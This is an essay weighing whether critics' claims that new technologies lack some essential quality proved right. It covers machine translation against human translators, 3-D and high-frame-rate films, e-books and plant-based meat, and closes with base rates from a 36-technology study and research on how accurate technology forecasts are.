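People did worse the next year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) put the human translation in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs, although it used texts deliberately chosen to be harder. One system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat the human translation in 10 pairs. The table gives the average scores. Those for Korean and for Japanese into Chinese are penalties for errors, so scores nearer zero are better.

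| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Human in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Yes |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Yes |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Yes |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Yes |
| Japanese to Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | Yes |
| English to Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 | Yes |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | No |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | No |
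| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | No |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | No |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | No |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | No |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | No |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | No |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | No |

The languages changed between the two years, so the drop from 7 of 11 to 6 of 15 does not by itself establish a trend. But both evaluations included Czech and Russian, and for both languages the human translation fell out of the top group in the second year.

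Some of these results are shaky. One annotator judged all the English-to-Czech translations, and another judged all the Czech-to-German ones. Thirty-nine annotators judged the English-to-Chinese translations, but their scores for the same passages correlated at only 0.23. The Maasai scores are so low for all the systems and the human translator that I would not draw any conclusion from them. The human translators were professionals, but nobody had edited their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would require.

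Human translations do even worse when errors are counted differently. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined WMT data in which experts had classified every error. The human translation came first in five of the six language pairs it examined from 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three from 2024. The two human versions for English to German came sixth and ninth out of 19. Depending on the language pair, between 19 and 87 per cent of the human-translated passages contained at least one marked error, which suggests that Bar-Hillel's "qualified human translators" set a lower standard than he assumed.

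Automatic scores can't settle this question. One system came first in nearly all of WMT's automatic rankings in 2025 but did considerably worse with human judges, probably because its makers had trained it on similar scores. Zouhar and colleagues reprint an item from the 2026 evaluation in which someone, apparently a racehorse trainer, recalls that "he" was "travelling beautifully". The human translator wrote in Czech that he galloped, while Google Translate used the Czech for going on a journey. Google's version got the lowest mark from people and the highest from the automatic metric.

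### Where machines still fail

Zouhar and colleagues asked hundreds of contributors for passages that the leading systems would mistranslate. They accepted a passage only if a person could translate it properly and at most two of about ten systems did. By September 2026 they had 3,456 passages in 109 languages, averaging about 20 words, each with rules describing the mistakes to look for. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the 911 passages they chose for testing, passing about 42 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol passed about a third, and Google Translate about 2 per cent.

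These numbers don't measure how well machines translate an ordinary page, because the contributors went looking for failures, but they do help show why the machines fail. When the researchers put the rules into the instructions, the language models' average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 per cent. Some rules almost stated the answer, but others only named the difficulty. When the models had to write their own rules first, they reached only 13 per cent. So the models can usually produce a good translation once someone has pointed out the difficulty, but they mostly fail to spot it themselves. Dreyfus would probably have called this a failure of zeroing in.

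People often miss the traps too. Bilingual raters gave the human translations 81 points out of 100 and Gemini's 77 before reading the rules, and 91 and 68 afterward. Some of that change may come from raters deferring to the rules, but it suggests that readers miss much of the remaining gap until somebody explains it.

Scores also depend on the kind of text. In the 2025 evaluation, a machine had the best overall score for translation from English into seven languages, excluding Maasai. Across those seven, the winning machine's scores averaged 96 for fiction, 90 for both social media and news, and 84 for speech. Speech probably scored lowest because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes.

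Machine translation is also weak on technical vocabulary. In a 2026 contest on translating scientific texts between English and Turkish, models were still well behind human experts at using the terms experts prefer, according to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*. This matters for judging Bar-Hillel's forecast because it was about science and technology, which WMT does not test. Still, his claim that machines would never even approach qualified translators, which held for more than half a century, is now hard to defend.

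### Fiction

Fiction got the highest scores, though most people would expect machines to do worst at literary translation. This surprised Kocmi and colleagues, who offered two explanations. They had selected difficult news but not difficult fiction, and annotators who hunt for errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but flat. The English sample was also just two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction website.

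The second explanation has good support. In 2024 Zhang, Zhao and Eger compared published literary translations with the output of nine systems. When students marked errors, they rated nearly 60 per cent of the human translations as no better than the machines'. When the judges picked the best and worst versions, they chose the human one as the best 80 to 100 per cent of the time. The machine versions were more literal and less varied. Those systems are two years old, so the gap may have narrowed, but we could not find out by counting errors.

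Some publishers are trying machine translation before it matches human work. Amazon introduced Kindle Translate, a machine translation service for self-published authors, in November 2025. A month later, French translators' associations protested that Harlequin, the romance publisher, was replacing its translators in France with software and people to correct it. Harlequin's owner called this a test. Romance series may be a market like the one small parish churches provided for the Hammond organ, where buyers care about price and the best human work was never the alternative.

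### Mass use came before parity

Bar-Hillel's forecast about adoption failed earlier than his forecast about quality. In April 2012 Google said that more than 200 million people used Google Translate each month, and that it translated about as much in a day as all the world's professional translators did in a year. By 2016 it was translating more than 100 billion words a day. It still used the statistical method, whose output was not considered close to a good translator's.

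Signs of this had appeared even in the 1960s. A nuclear laboratory in Tennessee and a European research centre in Italy regularly used Georgetown's system, although its output was bad enough that ALPAC printed a sample as a warning.

Bar-Hillel's own calculation helps to explain what happened. He assumed that a machine translation would cost £2 and have a hundred readers. If it costs nothing, each reader still loses six minutes, worth 10p, so the machine is cheaper overall whenever there are fewer than 20 readers. ALPAC used different costs and also arrived at 20. Somebody looking at a foreign web page or a message from a landlord is usually the only reader, and would never have hired a translator. Most of the 100 billion words a day were probably of this kind, and would not have been translated at all without a machine.

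The forecast stayed accurate for longer in paid translation. Machines did little of this work until the 2010s, and people still check much of their output. Bar-Hillel recommended this partnership between people and machines, so he deserves some credit.

### What has happened to translators?

Machine translation also began to affect jobs before it reached parity with human translators. In a 2025 paper, the Oxford economists Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets between 2010 and 2023. For each additional percentage point of Google Translate use, the number of translators grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. They estimate that without this slowdown there would have been about 28,000 more translating jobs. Places that took up Google Translate quickly may have differed in other ways, so I would treat the number as rough. These are also jobs that were never created,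 and the number of translators still grew.

The job outlook has become much worse. In 2021 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected jobs for translators and interpreters to grow by 24 per cent over ten years. For 2024 to 2034 it projects growth of 2 per cent. Median pay was $59,440 in May 2024, about 4 per cent more than a year before, but that figure leaves out the self-employed, who make up a large share of translators.

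Freelance translators, however, report losing work. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43 per cent said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer. Staff jobs have also been cut. In January 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said that technology had reduced the fund's staff of translators and interpreters from 200 to 50.

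Many of the remaining translators spend their time correcting machine drafts, and agencies usually pay less per word for this than for translation. Bar-Hillel had expected the savings to come from hiring editors who did not need to know the foreign language very well, but agencies often give the work to the same translators at the lower rate.

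## Which missing qualities stayed missing?

Digital projectors, compact discs and chess computers overcame most of the shortcomings their critics named, and machine translation has made good progress towards doing so. So far, 3-D films, films shown at 48 frames a second, e-books and plant-based meat have not overcome most of theirs. All four had serious backers, but the sceptics' forecasts have been more accurate to date.

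### 3-D films

Roger Ebert was wrong about digital projection but did much better with 3-D. In May 2010, five months after *Avatar* opened, he published "Why I Hate 3-D (And You Should Too)" in Newsweek. In the passage quoted in Christianity Today's *'Why I Hate 3-D (and You Should Too)'* (2010), he called 3-D "a waste of a perfectly good dimension" that added nothing essential to a film. He said it distracted some viewers, gave others headaches, darkened the picture, and was of no use to serious films for adults. He also argued that perspective already makes a flat picture look deep, so adding depth artificially can weaken the illusion. Sound & Vision's point-by-point reply, *Roger Ebert Hates 3D*, called "hate" far too strong a word but was somewhat sympathetic to that last argument.

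Peter Debruge, a critic at Variety, had disagreed with Ebert before *Avatar* came out. He thought 3-D's shortcomings were temporary. Filmmakers had needed time to learn how to use colour and sound, he wrote, and they had not yet worked out how to use 3-D.

In the United States and Canada, 3-D's share of box-office revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2010 to 12 per cent in 2017, according to Display Daily's *MPAA 3D cinema has hit an eight year low*. In Britain, it fell from over a quarter in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2023, according to Follows's *How are 3D movies performing at the box office*.

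3-D held up longer worldwide. It earned more than $8 billion a year for three years before falling 20 per cent to $6.7 billion in 2018, according to TheWrap's *How Disney Blockbusters Boost a Fizzling 3D Format*. The MPAA put the world's total box office at $38.6 billion in 2016, so 3-D earned more than a fifth of the total that year. Someone judging Ebert in 2016 could have called him right or wrong depending on which country they looked at.

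A shortage of equipment can't explain the decline, because cinemas had far more digital projectors in 2017 than in 2010. High prices and poor workmanship are more likely causes. Ebert put the surcharge at $5 to $7.50 a ticket. After *Avatar*, studios also hurried to convert films shot in 2-D to 3-D, and the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Ebert on 'The Last Airbender'* (2010) calls one of them, *Clash of the Titans*, "awful-looking". Audiences may have rejected bad 3-D at a high price but been willing to keep paying for good 3-D, as they had for *Avatar*.

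Follows cites the best evidence against this, a YouGov survey of almost 3,000 Britons taken a couple of years after *Avatar*. Fewer than a quarter thought 3-D improved a trip to the cinema, and 59 per cent were indifferent or didn't know. The question was about the experience, not value for money, so price is unlikely to explain the answers, though bad conversions might. Only 17 per cent disagreed that 3-D was a passing phase, so the British public's forecast was fairly accurate.

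If the gap is only slow to close, 3-D should recover once cinemas can show a bright picture without glasses or a surcharge. The recovery would have to include ordinary releases, because one spectacular film would be weak evidence. Follows thinks 3-D will probably return in some form, because it has before. American 3-D releases peaked in 1953 and crashed, then revived briefly in the 1970s and 1980s. That history also counts against Debruge's comparison with sound, because sound films took over within a few years of catching on in the late 1920s.

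### Films at 48 frames a second

Ebert wanted filmmakers to pursue higher frame rates instead of 3-D (Engadget, *Roger Ebert gives 3D thumbs down, shocking headlines two thumbs up*, 2010). He had admired 48 frames a second since the MaxiVision demonstration in 1999. Doubling the usual 24 frames a second makes the jumps between pictures smaller and usually reduces the blur within each one, so fast movement looks smoother and sharper.

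In April 2012 the director Peter Jackson showed cinema owners in Las Vegas ten minutes of *The Hobbit* at 48 frames a second. Many of the journalists there disliked it. JoBlo's *Has the Cinemacon reaction to The Hobbit's 48fps footage soured the film?* quotes one who found it "too real", like a filmed stage play, and another who compared it to 1970s BBC drama and to soap operas on a badly adjusted television. Their complaint was unusual because nobody denied that the new picture was sharper. The picture lacked the look of cinema, which comes partly from the old format's defects.

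Jackson and James Cameron both considered high frame rates the next important chapter in cinema (Owano, 2012, *High frame rate cinema booed but shows will go on*). Jackson predicted that audiences would need time to get used to the look but would then be hooked. His evidence, according to ScreenCrush, was that some of the hostile viewers had stopped minding by the time Gollum appeared later in the same reel.

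When the film opened that December, only about 450 of some 4,000 cinemas showed it at 48 frames a second, according to Film Comment's *The Hobbit An Unexpected Journey*. Many viewers felt more immersed in the story, but a good number found the picture unconvincing and distracting. The psychologist Arthur Shimamura was disappointed and, like the journalists, was reminded of old videotaped television. Only a handful of features have used high frame rates since.

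In laboratory tests, people prefer the higher frame rates by a wide margin. Wilcox, Allison and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence that Viewers Prefer Higher Frame Rate Film*, showed about 50 psychology students pairs of ten-second 3-D clips. In one, a woman walks a bicycle behind a tall fence, much like the picket-fence scene that impressed Ebert. The students preferred 48 and 60 frames per second to 24 overall, and also for realism, smoothness, clarity and depth. Allison, Wilcox and colleagues (2016), in *Expert Viewers' Preferences for Higher Frame Rate 3D Film*, got much the same result from 40 imaging professionals, who were older and might have been expected to favor the look of film. In *The Effect of Frame Rate on 3D Video Quality and Bitrate* (2018), viewers rated 3-D video between 2 and 5 out of 10 at 24 frames per second, and above 8 at 48 or 60.

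These experiments probably didn't test what the critics disliked. The critics had complained that the sets looked like sets and the actors looked like actors, but Wilcox's team filmed on location without elaborate costumes or make-up, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A ten-second clip also has no story that an unconvincing picture could spoil. Allison and colleagues accept that people who have just been asked about smoothness and clarity may give those qualities more weight in their overall verdict than they would in a cinema. One researcher on both teams worked for Christie, which makes cinema projectors. Although the experiments are good evidence that viewers like the sharper picture, they are weak evidence that viewers would prefer a whole film made that way.

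Limited supply is a serious rival explanation for the failure of high frame rates. Few cinemas showed *The Hobbit* at 48 frames per second, and those that did showed it in 3-D, so anyone who disliked the glasses could not choose the higher rate. High frame rates may have failed partly because they were tied to 3-D, which was already declining. The objection may also have come from habit. If 24 frames looks like cinema only because films have always looked that way, the objection should fade as people see more of the alternative, as Jackson expected.

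A fair test would bring the same people back for several full-length films, shown without 3-D at both frame rates, on the same screen and at the same price. If their dislike of 48 frames per second wore off, the gap would be slow to close rather than permanent. Filmmakers can also vary the frame rate within a film. Wilcox and colleagues suggested basing it on the amount of movement in a scene, and Cameron did something similar in *Avatar: The Way of Water* in 2022.

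### E-books

The novelist Annie Proulx wrote in 1994 that nobody would ever sit down to read a novel on a "twitchy little screen". By 2010 the opposite forecast was more fashionable. That summer Nicholas Negroponte, who co-founded MIT's Media Lab, said digital books would replace paper ones as the dominant form within five years.

For a while Negroponte looked right. E-books rose from 0.05 per cent of American publishers' revenue in 2002 to 17 per cent in 2011 and 22.6 per cent in 2012, according to *Ebooks made up 22.55 percent of all US publishing revenue in 2012*, which also reported slowing growth. The share then fell to about 17 per cent of consumer publishing in 2016 and 11 per cent in the first ten months of 2025. The earlier figures may not cover quite the same publishers, but the fall is too large for that to matter much.

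American publishers earned $21.7 billion from consumer books in 2025, 76.3 per cent of it from print, according to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report*. Across the whole industry, e-books earned $2.2 billion, less than the $2.5 billion from digital audiobooks. Negroponte was clearly wrong, but so was the claim that "nobody" would read books on a screen. E-books nearly replaced one kind of print book, the small, cheap mass-market paperback.

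The New Publishing Standard points out that these statistics omit self-published e-books and Amazon's subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, which paid authors and small presses almost $700 million in 2025. That is a large omission next to the $2.2 billion of e-book revenue they count. But print earned about $16.6 billion from consumer books, so e-books would need more than $14 billion of uncounted revenue to match it. E-books probably make up a larger share of reading than of revenue, since they tend to be cheaper and some people read a great many of them.

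It is harder to show that a missing quality held e-books back. The lack Proulx named was arguably temporary, because the electronic-ink screens of e-readers like the Kindle look fairly steady and paper-like. Readers who stayed with print mention other qualities, such as the feel of a book and being able to lend it or keep it on a shelf. Blind tests can't measure these qualities because readers can tell a paperback from a Kindle.

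Price may explain as much as loyalty to paper does. The largest publishers regained control of their e-book prices in 2014 and 2015 and many prices went up, so a new e-book often cost nearly as much as the paperback. The growth of audiobooks also makes a general loyalty to paper a less convincing explanation. Revenue from digital audio rose by nearly 80 per cent between 2020 and 2024, according to the Association of American Publishers, although an audiobook has no pages to feel and no place on a shelf. People can listen to an audiobook while driving, when they can't read print, but an e-book mostly does what a paperback already does.

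Of the four cases, this one has the weakest evidence that quality was the cause. A large publisher could improve that evidence by selling a random selection of its new e-books at half price for a year or two. If readers switched from print and stayed, price had been the obstacle. If the quality gap was instead closing slowly, the e-book share would start rising again at unchanged prices as the devices improved. It isn't rising noticeably yet. In 2025 e-book revenue from consumer books grew by 3.0 per cent and consumer publishing as a whole by 2.7 per cent.

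### Plant-based meat

Plant-based burgers meant to fool meat eaters reached American shops and restaurants around 2016. Pat Brown, the founder of Impossible Foods, wanted to replace animals in food production entirely by 2035. Many supporters believed that most people would switch once plant-based meat matched real meat on price, taste and convenience. Rethink Priorities' *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* describes and disputes this view.

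The main objectors were customers who tried the products and stopped buying them, rather than a single critic like Ebert. They tend to say that the taste and price disappointed them, according to the Good Food Institute's *Growth and challenges in the sector*. The institute promotes alternatives to meat, so it had no motive to invent the complaint.

Plant-based meat made up 1.7 per cent of American retail sales of packaged meat in 2024 and about 0.8 per cent of all retail meat sales (AgFunderNews, *Plant-based meat by numbers*). Its sales fell another 10 per cent in 2025, to $1 billion, and unit sales fell 11 per cent (AgFunderNews, *US alt-meat slump continues, but plant protein gains traction in beverages*). Sales of refrigerated plant-based meat, which shops stock beside real meat, have dropped almost to their 2019 level, according to Prepared Foods.

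The taste gap is unusually well measured. Van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto (2026), in *Open-source benchmarking of plant-based and animal meats*, report a blind test that NECTAR, a non-profit initiative, ran between November 2024 and January 2025. In restaurants in San Francisco and New York, 2,684 meat eaters tried plant-based products, each served in a typical dish, and a top-selling real meat from the same category. The test covered 121 plant-based products in 14 categories, and about a hundred people rated each one from 1 (dislike very much) to 7 (like very much).

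Real meat averaged 5.7, the best plant-based product in each category 5.0, and all the plant-based products 4.3. The table gives the percentage of tasters who chose 6 or 7.

| Product | Liked the real meat | Liked the plant-based products, on average | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbreaded chicken fillet | 54% | 32% | 22 |
| Burger | 62% | 36% | 26 |
| Breakfast sausage | 63% | 37% | 26 |
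| Chicken nuggets | 61% | 34% | 27 |
| Breaded chicken fillet | 57% | 28% | 29 |
| Sliced ham | 73% | 34% | 39 |
| Sliced turkey | 76% | 37% | 39 |
| Unbreaded chicken strips | 64% | 25% | 39 |
| Hot dog | 65% | 25% | 40 |
| Meatballs | 74% | 32% | 42 |
| Steak | 66% | 21% | 45 |
| Pulled pork | 81% | 35% | 46 |
| Bratwurst | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| Bacon | 77% | 19% | 58 |

The five smallest gaps are in the five categories where people liked the real meat least. Tasters liked plant-based pulled pork about as much as plant-based burgers, but the gap was larger for pulled pork because they liked the real version more than anything else they tried. So a small gap can mean that the imitation is good or that tasters didn't especially like the original.

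The best products came closer. Impossible's unbreaded chicken fillet scored only 0.1 points below real chicken, and the difference was not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, 40 per cent of tasters preferred the real chicken, 32 per cent preferred Impossible's and 28 per cent scored them equally. So 60 per cent rated the plant-based fillet at least as highly, but elsewhere the paper gives 48 per cent for the same category and doesn't explain the difference. A hundred tasters are also too few to rule out a modest gap. The researchers picked this fillet as the best of ten by its score in the same test, so luck probably helped it come first and made it look slightly better than it is.

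Taste does seem to affect sales. Plant-based products have about 14 per cent of the market for burgers and ground meat, 10 per cent for meatballs and 6 per cent for nuggets, all categories where they do fairly well against meat in the test. For bacon and hot dogs, where they do badly, the share is below 1 per cent. This is the best evidence that quality matters, although sales could also affect quality, since companies have more reason to improve products that already sell.

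But taste can't be the whole explanation. Tasters who didn't know what they were eating also rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and the best plant-based burger came within 0.1 points of the beef one. If those ratings decided sales, plant-based burgers should have much more than 14 per cent of the market. Price is the obvious alternative explanation, because plant-based meat often costs two to four times as much as conventional meat, according to the Good Food Institute. In 2025 the volume of plant-based food sold rose in France, Germany, Italy and Spain as the price gap narrowed, Dairynews7x7 reports, though it fell in Britain. Expectations may matter too. Vox took NECTAR's results as a sign that some of the distaste for plant-based meat is "just in our heads".

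NECTAR's parent organization helped to pay for the study and wants such products to succeed, but the main finding, that real meat won in every category, runs against that interest. Later researchers can also use the data as a baseline. If the same test in 2030 finds that bacon's gap has fallen from 2.0 points to 0.5, the gap is closing slowly. If burgers match beef on taste and price by then and still don't sell, buyers probably prefer meat from animals for reasons that no recipe will satisfy.

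Dairy substitutes have come closer to matching the original than meat substitutes have. *Taste gap narrows for plant-based dairy* (FoodNavigator-USA, 2026) reports that some plant-based creamers and milks made for coffee matched or beat the dairy versions in NECTAR's 2026 tests, while cheese and yogurt still trailed. This progress makes it risky to predict that the gap in meat will last. Closing the gap doesn't guarantee sales, however, since American retail sales of plant-based milk fell by 2 per cent in 2025.

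### Why a lasting gap is never a final verdict

A verdict of "lasting" is always provisional, but a verdict of "temporary" becomes final once the newcomer reaches parity in a sound test. Nobody can undo Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. (The test does have to be sound: Microsoft's announcement of parity in translation in 2018 didn't survive better tests.)

This asymmetry distorts any count of how often objectors were right, because cases can move from "lasting" to "temporary" but hardly ever back. Suppose that every gap eventually closes, and that each open gap has a 5 per cent chance of closing in any given year. After 15 years, about 46 out of 100 gaps would still be open. Somebody counting then would conclude that almost half the objectors had identified a lasting gap, although none of them had. Similarly, somebody counting real cases in 1996 would have scored both Hofstadter's guess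 about chess and Bar-Hillel's forecast about translation quality as correct so far.

So today's count is an upper limit on how many of these gaps will last, and that limit is least informative for young technologies. Verdicts about adoption, by contrast, can change in either direction. Vinyl looked finished in 1990 but later revived, and 3-D has come back more than once.

A count should therefore record how long each quality has been missing. By that standard, 3-D is the strongest of the four cases, with more than seventy years of attempts since its first boom. Plant-based meat is the weakest, because the products designed to fool meat eaters are only about ten years old. Ebert's forecast about digital projection also looked right after ten years, but digital projection was growing quickly by then, while American sales of plant-based meat are shrinking.

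## How often have such objections been right?

Nobody seems to have collected quality-gap objections systematically and checked how they turned out. The closest evidence is a study of 36 technologies, in which newcomers that started out worse than the incumbent overtook it about a third of the time. Studies of technology forecasts show how much weight to give an expert's opinion or a prediction that nothing will change.

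### Why famous mistakes don't give a rate

Most arguments about expert forecasts rely on examples. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, noticed that believers in long-range forecasting list forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list failures. Quartz's *Famous predictions about future that were wrong* concludes from a list of failures that experts tend to get the direction of change right but are "systematically wrong" about its pace and consequences. Failures alone can't establish that, since there might be far more successes.

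In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird examined four cases that the writers Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky had used to show that confident dismissals by scientists are unreliable. In one, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933. Aird argued that people looking for such mistakes would find four almost as easily if experts were right 99 per cent of the time as if they were right 1 per cent of the time. If experts had confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies, they would have made 10 mistakes at the first rate and 990 at the second, and either number would be enough to fill a list of four.

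The examples can also be weaker than they sound. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", but when asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Events given a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Wilbur Wright supposedly said in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, but the evidence is his own recollection in 1908, when the story made the brothers' success more impressive.

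One reader commenting on *Failures in technology forecasting?* pointed out that even hand-picked cases set a minimum for how often important advances surprise nearly everybody. If history contains only 100 important advances and two of them did so, the rate is at least 2 per cent. But a minimum that low is little help in judging a new objection.

Measuring how often forecasts are right requires choosing them before looking at the results. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu took the forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. State of AI Report's *Predictions* page grades every forecast made in that annual review, which gives a hit rate of 33 out of 69. However, neither collection is about quality-gap objections.

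### Thirty-six technologies in seven markets

*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) avoids selective quotation by following technologies instead of forecasts. It covers every technology ever sold in seven markets, even those that never got beyond a niche. It counts two products as different technologies only if they work on different scientific principles, so a light-emitting diode (LED) is a different technology from an incandescent bulb, but a compact fluorescent lamp is the same technology as a fluorescent tube.

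For each market they picked one main measure of quality, something that most buyers cared about:

| Market | Technologies | Main measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Computer memory | 9 | Megabytes per square inch |
| Display monitors | 6 | Pixels per square inch |
| Computer printers | 5 | Dots per square inch |
| Electric lighting | 5 | Lumens (units of light) per watt |
| Music recording | 5 | Megabytes per square inch |
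| Painkillers | 3 | Number of patients treated for each one helped |
| Data transfer | 3 | Bits per second |

They then used technical journals, company reports and museum records to trace how well the best product of each technology performed, over an average of about 50 years.

The dominant technology is whichever one performs best on the main measure when a newcomer goes on sale. Sood and Tellis call the newcomer's entry a lower attack if it performs worse than the dominant technology at that moment, and an upper attack if it performs better. A crossing happens when the newcomer overtakes the dominant technology in performance. They also noted whether a firm selling the newcomer displaced the largest firm in the market, to test Clayton Christensen's theory that inferior newcomers often bring down established firms.

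A quality-gap objection makes sense when a technology enters with a lower attack, and a crossing means that the gap has closed. Sood and Tellis report that 47 per cent of the 36 technologies, or 17, entered with a lower attack. Six of these, or 35 per cent, later crossed.

The percentages in the paper also allow a fuller count, though rounding could make a number or two wrong by one:

| | Started below | Started above | All |
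|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 17 | 19 | 36 |
| Passed the dominant technology | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Also displaced the leading firm | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The usual objection to a new technology that starts out worse is that it will never be as good as the dominant one. That objection would have been right about 11 of the 17, so on this evidence it is right more often than not.

In the last row, which concerns adoption, five of the six newcomers that caught up from below also produced a new market leader, and none of the 11 that stayed behind did. This supports the step from quality to adoption better than most of the individual cases do, but it has two weaknesses. Sood and Tellis do not count a displacement when the largest firm itself switches to the new technology, so a new technology could take over a market without appearing in the row. They also chose measures that most buyers cared about,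 and a newcomer that lacks something only experts care about might do much better.

Outperforming the incumbent did not guarantee a new technology's success either. Incandescent bulbs remained the most popular electric lamps for decades after more efficient ones appeared.

Sood and Tellis conclude that starting below reduces a newcomer's chance of displacing the leading firm. Their statistical model allows for price, firm size and several other factors. In the raw counts, newcomers that started below did better, displacing the leader in 5 of 17 cases, compared with 3 of 19 for those that started above. With only eight displacements in all, neither result deserves much weight.

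Newcomers with a lower price were more likely to overtake the dominant technology, but only about 12 per cent of those that started out worse were cheaper when they went on sale. Most were both worse and more expensive. In a later summary for managers, Sood and Tellis (2014) add that price was less important than quality. New technologies also almost always offered some other advantage. The first LCD monitors, for example, had a worse picture than glass-tube monitors but were more compact.

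### How uncertain is the rate?

Seventeen technologies are not many. One way to express the uncertainty is to begin by treating every possible rate, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. After 6 crossings and 11 failures to cross, the probability of each possible rate *p* is proportional to

*p*⁶ × (1 − *p*)¹¹

This is the Beta(7, 12) distribution. Its mean is 7/19, or 37 per cent, and there is a 90 per cent probability that the true rate lies between 20 and 55 per cent. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 17 technologies as independent, although several competed in the same market against the same rival.

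The rate is probably also a little low, for three reasons:

- A newcomer has to pass the dominant technology, and drawing level doesn't count. A quality-gap objection fails as soon as the newcomer reaches parity.
- Some of the 17 may have had nothing to overtake. Seven of the 36 technologies were the first in their markets. Five of the 19 that started above never passed anything, presumably because they were among those seven, which would leave two first technologies among the 17. One of these is the incandescent lamp. Without the two, the rate is 6 out of 15, or 40 per cent.
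- Some gaps have closed since the data ended. LEDs went on sale in 1971 and had still not overtaken the best lamps by 2000, when the lighting records stop. The best LED lamps now give more than 200 lumens per watt, which is more than any lamp in those records. Counting LEDs as a success raises the rate to 7 out of 15, or 47 per cent.

Of the 18 technologies that went on sale before 1960, 8 overtook the dominant technology, compared with 12 of the 18 that came later, even though the later group had less time to do so. The difference could easily be due to chance. The figures also include technologies that started above the dominant one, so they don't show that those starting below it have become more likely to close the gap.

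A technology that overtakes another does not always stay ahead. In four cases, two in computer memory and two in lighting, the technology that had fallen behind regained the lead. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years while arc-discharge lamps improved and passed them, but gas-discharge lamps took back the lead after almost 20 years. A fair demonstration that a new technology has matched the incumbent therefore remains valid, but it does not rule out later improvement by the incumbent.

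The more serious difficulty is applying the rate to qualities such as warmth or intuition. Every measure in the study is a number that engineers or doctors were already trying to improve. For music recording, it is the amount of data that fits on a square inch, which has nothing to do with how a record sounds. The study therefore can't show whether the CD closed the gap that record collectors complained about. It could easily have included Boner's missing harmonics, which can be measured, but not Richards's "hollow, dry, and dead".

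The 17 newcomers may also differ from the ones that attract objections. One of the 36 technologies is the acoustic delay line, an early computer memory that stored data as pulses of sound. It is unlikely to have provoked a public campaign. Experts usually attack a newcomer when it looks likely to succeed, so gaps that provoke a public objection probably close more than 35 per cent of the time. But an expert may also object because they know the gap is hard to close. How much weight such an objection deserves depends on how well experts forecast.

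Newer research has not replaced these figures. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, found that new technologies frequently disrupt old ones but that this is "not a given", partly because many people go on using both. They studied how an old technology loses its users, not whether the new one had caught up in quality. Data on either question are rare. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) explains that sales totals cannot show one product replacing another, because researchers need to know what each person used before and after. The study could trace this for mobile phones only because it had individual customers' records.

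### Does it matter who makes the forecast?

A quality-gap objection usually comes from an expert and predicts that things will stay roughly as they are. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) tested whether either feature makes a prediction more accurate by comparing Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that the status quo would continue did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change. General technical expertise improved accuracy weakly at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not improve it. Armstrong and Sotala likewise could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts' among 95 predictions of when artificial intelligence would arrive.

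Wise's results count against believing an organist about electric organs just because organists know organs. They also count against assuming that the organist must be wrong because experts always underestimate new technology. *Futurism's Track Record* comes close to this second view, giving the impression that educated opinion "almost always massively underestimates" what will become technically possible. But the same post acknowledges that a systematic survey is lacking, so its impression is weaker evidence than Wise's count.

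Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than they predicted the technology itself. This fits the record of objectors such as the Hammond's critics, who were often better at judging a product than its market.

#### The optimists of 1967

Optimists have a similar record. In *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate the forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each expert rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

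About 45 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts passed. The best-rated included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to the home. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The futurist Andy Hines later assessed the same list alone and found that 49 per cent had clearly happened and another 25 per cent had come close. Counting both groups as correct would bring the total to 74 per cent, below the 90 to 95 per cent that Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected.

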